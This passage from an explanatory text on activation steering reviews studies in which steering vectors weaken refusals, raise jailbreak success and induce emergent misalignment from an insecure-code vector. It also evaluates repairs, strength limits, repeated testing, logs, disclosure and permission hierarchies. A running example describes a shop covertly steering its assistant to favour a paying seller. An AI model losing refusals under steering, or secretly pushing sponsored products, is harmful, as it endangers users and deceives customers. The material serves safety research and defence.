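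To test a more specific version, Li and colleagues computed a *refusal direction* $\hat r$, the difference between the average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and measured the cosine between it and each steering vector. Under one of the templates, this cosine correlated strongly with the effect on safety in five of the six models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. On Qwen 14B, for example, when the cosine was 0.1 lower, the attack success rate rose about 18 points more per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship.

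Li and colleagues subtracted the component along $\hat r$ from each vector before steering, but this reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15 to 25% in most cases. So the overlap with $\hat r$ causes only a small part of the damage, although it is a good warning sign. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that opposes one of them may tend to oppose the others. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component.

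Some of the safety loss may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Xiong and colleagues note that Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even steering in random directions can break a model's safety. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of Li and colleagues' vectors made models refuse more.

A second possible explanation is that steering changes the first few words of a reply. As in Zhu and Zhu's safety test, a reply that opens with "Sorry" is likely to become a refusal, whereas JSON opens with a bracket. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed next-token probabilities most over the first few tokens, especially in replies to harmful requests. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the early changes cause the harmful answers. A direct test would leave the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply unsteered, then switch the vector on. If refusals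 returned, the opening words would be the main problem, and delaying steering would be a simple safeguard for any vector that still worked when applied late.

### A vector from insecure code

When developers fine-tune a model on insecure code, it can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They derived a vector from the changes this training makes to hidden states and added it to the original model without changing its weights. The table gives the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of about 300 harmful requests.

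| Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original, steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original, steered with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

Steering with the insecure-code vector raised both rates on all six models. The secure-code vector produced no harmful replies, which suggests that the content of the training data matters. However, Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have produced none simply because it was shorter.

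"Misalignment" may also be too broad a word for this result. Both test sets consist of direct requests for harmful material, and a model that had only lost its refusals would fail them too. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes misalignment from the loss of refusals, in which a fine-tuned model could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving harmful answers to open-ended questions. A clearer test would ask the steered model innocent questions, such as how to deal with a difficult neighbour, and count how often it gives harmful advice.

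The furniture shop wouldn't deliberately train a model on insecure code, but it might download someone else's vector or compute one from unchecked data. The insecure-code vector raised the rate of harmful replies in all 16 categories of request, including malware, financial advice and political campaigning. An engineer who tested it only on programming tasks would have missed most of the damage.

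### What attackers without white-box access can do

Mishra and colleagues object to a common inference from such experiments. They prove that steered hidden states match no prompt, though this doesn't settle what a prompt can make a model do. As a practical example, they compared steering with a simple text-only attack on two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had extra training to resist attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which is a crude measure.

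| Model | No attack | Text-only attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Hardened Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The hardened model shows that a model can be vulnerable to steering without being vulnerable to that text attack, though a different prompt might still succeed against it. On the other five models in the comparison, both steering and the text attack worked most of the time. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

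The objection doesn't apply to open models, because anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access, or to *Steering Externalities*, where the developer had already added the vector and the attackers used only text. Like those attackers, a customer of the furniture shop couldn't see or change the formality vector, but it would be active whenever she sent a message.

### Repairing the vector

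Researchers have tested ways to repair a harmful vector, and Salvi and colleagues tested one form of disclosure. The studies in this section didn't test approved lists, logs or an order of authority as safeguards, so the arguments for them rely mostly on reasoning.

The simpler repair is to change the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 36% with the old vector to 5% with the new one, close to the 4% without steering in this test. Under the automated attack, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model refused 1% of harmless requests, so about half of the small original benefit remained. They call this study preliminary, and it covers one model.

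Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the harmful part of a vector instead of assuming that it lies along the known refusal direction. Their method looks for a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 and removes it:

$$v^* = v - (\hat r^{\top} v)\,\hat r, \qquad \min_{\hat r}\; L_{\text{safety}} \;\text{ subject to }\; L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon,\;\; L_{\text{false}} \le 0$$

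$L_{\text{safety}}$ is high if the steered model is less likely than the original to begin refusing harmful requests. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how much the vector's intended effect has changed, and $\varepsilon$ is the change the engineer will accept. $L_{\text{false}}$ measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average attack success across three steered behaviours and seven kinds of attack, three of which the search did not use.

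| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is separate from the useful part, but their results could also mean that part of the repair is an extra push towards refusal. Adding $v^*$ is the same as adding $v$ and a second vector, $-(\hat r^{\top} v)\,\hat r$, and the search rewards any increase in refusals of harmful requests, even beyond the original level. On Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vector made the model considerably safer than it was without steering. The distinction matters little for a shop as long as its assistant still answers harmless questions. Li and Kasneci report only a minimal effect on those, but the repair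 requires a new search for each vector.

### Strength limits and repeated tests

A limit on steering strength protects safety only if it is based on safety tests. The shop's engineer set $\alpha_{\max}$ at the largest strength that left replies readable. Xiong and colleagues used a similar rule for their compliance vector, choosing a strength at which answers were about as good as the unsteered model's. The attack success rate at that strength was 38.5%.

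Testing only the highest steering strength can also miss harmful behavior at intermediate strengths. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, the share of coherent harmful replies rose with strength to 37.4%, then fell to zero at the highest strength they tried. The drop came from a loss of coherence rather than a return of safety, since only 4 of the model's 313 replies at that strength were still coherent.

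Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test a model with and without steering before release, to include automated attacks, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. A new version of the model is an equally good reason to repeat them. Testing every combination of settings can take many runs. Three steering controls with 11 settings each give 1,331 combinations, and testing each with 100 harmful requests would produce 133,100 replies. If a developer tested 300 combinations chosen at random and found no problem, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all combinations would fail the same test. However, a hostile user who can change the settings can search for combinations that fail. Limiting each control to three settings leaves 27 combinations, few enough to test them all.

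### Approved lists, logs and disclosure

An approved list limits operators to signals that someone has checked. Goodfire did something like this when it removed features linked to harmful content from its menu. Each entry should specify the vector, the layer, the range of strengths and the model version. Hewitt's experiments show that one vector can do unrelated things at different strengths, so a list that names only "formality" would allow settings that no one has checked.

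A log of the same details for every reply would expose the payment from Oakline, as long as the shop couldn't alter the log. An auditor with the log and the model could replay the customers' questions with and without the vector to get the figure of 31 in 100 that the outside tester lacked. Salvi and colleagues similarly argue that prompted persuasion is hard to audit without access to a system's objectives and logs. The provider of a rented model could keep the log, but a shop that runs an open model keeps its own, so an auditor would need a legal right to inspect the shop's machines.

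Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels and a warning roughly doubled detection accuracy, but 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who know about a bias may still follow good arguments for a product. A notice such as "Oakline pays us for sales" would at least let the customer look elsewhere, and an "off" switch would let her compare the two recommendations. Neither would protect her from a vector the shop had decided to hide.

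### Who may change what

Providers already rank some settings. OpenAI, for example, puts its safety rules above a user's choice of ChatGPT personality. If the furniture shop limited its dial to 7, a customer who asked for 9 would get 7.

Work on authorised safety settings applies the same idea to relaxing refusals, which some professionals need. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes models that adapt to different safety configurations, and recommends that only authorised users change a configuration, through a review process. In *Palette* (2026), the provider keeps a set of *adapters*, small trained additions to the model that each relax refusals in one field. The provider's system loads the adapters that match a customer's verified permissions, and the customer uses the resulting model without handling the adapters. A provider could store steering vectors in the same way.

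A model can ignore a written instruction that breaks the provider's rules, but a steering vector is added directly to the model's hidden states, not given as an instruction. Software outside the model therefore has to check who is requesting the change, what they are allowed to change and by how much before it adds the vector.

A simple ranking of provider, operator and user would still let the shop favour Oakline, because the shop, as operator, ranks above its customers. The provider would also need rules that protect users from operators, such as a ban on undisclosed signals that favour a seller. It could enforce these rules by accepting only vectors it had built or tested itself, but it would then have to refuse some useful ones.
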